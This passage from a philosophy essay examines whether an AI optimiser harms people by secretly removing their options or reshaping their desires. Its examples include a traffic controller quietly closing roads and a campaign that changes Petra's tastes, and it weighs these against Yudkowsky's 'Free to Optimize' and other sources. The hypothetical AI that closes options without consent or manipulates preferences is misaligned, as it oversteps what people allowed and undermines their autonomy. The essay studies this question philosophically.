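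Ruan (2026) makes a similar point in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* about AI systems, which could become highly effective at satisfying wants they helped to create or narrow. A desire theory could count this loss by including desires about one's whole life. If Petra wants her tastes to be her own, the campaign has frustrated that desire even though she likes the result. If Omar wants to have alternatives, the closure has frustrated that desire too. In both cases, a desire theorist can count the loss only by considering desires beyond the person's ranking of roads.

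| Theory of well-being | Omar, whose other roads closed secretly | Petra, whom a campaign persuaded to prefer C |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss | No loss if C is now as pleasant as A was |
| Desires about roads only | No loss | No loss by her new ranking, a loss of 6 by her old one |
| Desires about one's life as a whole | Loss if he wants to have alternatives | Loss if she wants her tastes to be her own |
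| Objective list including autonomy, with an adequate range | No loss unless the closure makes him less independent | Loss if the campaign was manipulative |
| Objective list including autonomy, with the best range | Loss if the other roads could engage him | Loss if the campaign was manipulative |

Petra still differs from Omar in that she once had a ranking by which her present life is worse, so an observer who knew her then has some evidence that something happened to her. Nothing Omar has ever wanted or felt would provide such evidence, unless he mentioned that he liked having other roads.

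### Objecting without claiming that anyone is worse off

Someone who thinks Omar is as well off as Nadia can still object to what happened to him, most simply by treating freedom as a separate value and adding it to welfare. If each open road adds 0.1, a controller should close B and C only if that improves the drive by more than 0.2.

The difficulty, which Keller raised, is that such a value can require making somebody worse off without benefiting anyone. One reply is that autonomy is an excellence, which makes a life more admirable without making it better for the person living it. Wall mentions this possibility, and Mill's question about a person's worth suggests it. But few people will think Omar's life less admirable because of a gate he never saw.

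A second approach appeals to rights, which limit what others may do to people even when the result is the same. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2020), Sen says that sentencing somebody without a proper trial can infringe their rights whatever a fair trial would have decided. Omar might likewise have had a right to a hearing before anybody closed the roads, even though he would have gone on taking A.

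A right to a hearing explains the complaint without making unused roads valuable, but the town could still close the roads after a fair hearing. A right to the roads themselves is harder to defend. Wall argues that a person's interest in an option gives them a claim to it only if the interest is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on others. Even the farmer may have no claim to a way of life that would be very expensive to preserve. Omar's interest in roads he will never use is extremely weak, so other people would hardly have a duty to maintain them for him. They might still have a duty to him not to close the roads for no reason.

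winstonne wanted boundaries around other agents' freedoms, with steep penalties for an AI system that crossed one. For example, the traffic controller could not bulldoze a neighbourhood without first negotiating with the residents. winstonne also thought that agents gain from respecting one another's freedoms because others respect theirs in return.

But almost everything anyone does closes some option for somebody. A person who builds a house, for example, prevents others from walking across the plot. A system that could never remove an option without permission could do hardly anything. The proposal therefore needs a baseline that specifies which options people are entitled to keep. winstonne used property rights, which protect the residents of the neighbourhood but not Omar, who doesn't own road B. If we instead protected every option that people have today, we would also protect options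 that they acquired unfairly. Choosing a good baseline therefore depends on already having a good theory of who is entitled to what. The commenter who replied to winstonne liked the general vision but said that a system under very strict limits might do silly things and lose out to other forces, because it wouldn't be making choices to defend any particular state of affairs.

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky worries that help can be strong enough to remove the link between what people choose and what happens to them. He notes that courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it, and suggests that a powerful AI might likewise help in ways people can predict and plan around.

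In his example, an AI aims to ensure that a person ends up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. On one view, she made nearly all the money herself. On another, her efforts made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing. A different AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. It helps her much more, but every dollar she earns adds to the total she ends up with.

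| What she earns | Total with an AI that ensures at least $1,000,000 | Total with an AI that always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The two views of the $250 gift differ over what to hold fixed. Without working, she would have had only $250 if we hold the gift fixed, but a million if we hold the AI's policy fixed. A commenter suggested that what matters is how the AI would have acted if she had worked more or less hard. That seems right, and the same test applies to a controller that would lower a gate only if the driver turned towards B.

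Yudkowsky describes the objection to such help as a desire "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent", and argues that people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do. A desire theorist can count steering one's own life as part of welfare, but only for people who want it.

He tentatively proposes a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes, as they use gravity. The controller might publish a timetable for the traffic lights but never adjust them for a particular car. Commenters doubted that this would be enough. Improved rules might be so complicated that following them would feel like living under an alien mind. And an AI that could predict what everyone would do under each set of rules would still determine the result by choosing one.

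A more basic problem in the driver's case is that "Roads B and C are permanently closed" is a stable rule that anybody can understand. Stable rules let people plan with the options they have, but don't guarantee them any particular options.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, put more emphasis on who decides a system's goals. They want AI to support human flourishing, but warn against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximise, and think users and communities should choose the goals. That would rule out a campaign to change Petra's tastes without her consent, but it is less clear that it would keep B and C open. A driver who asks the controller for the smoothest possible journey has chosen the goal, but may not know that the controller will close the coastal road to achieve it.
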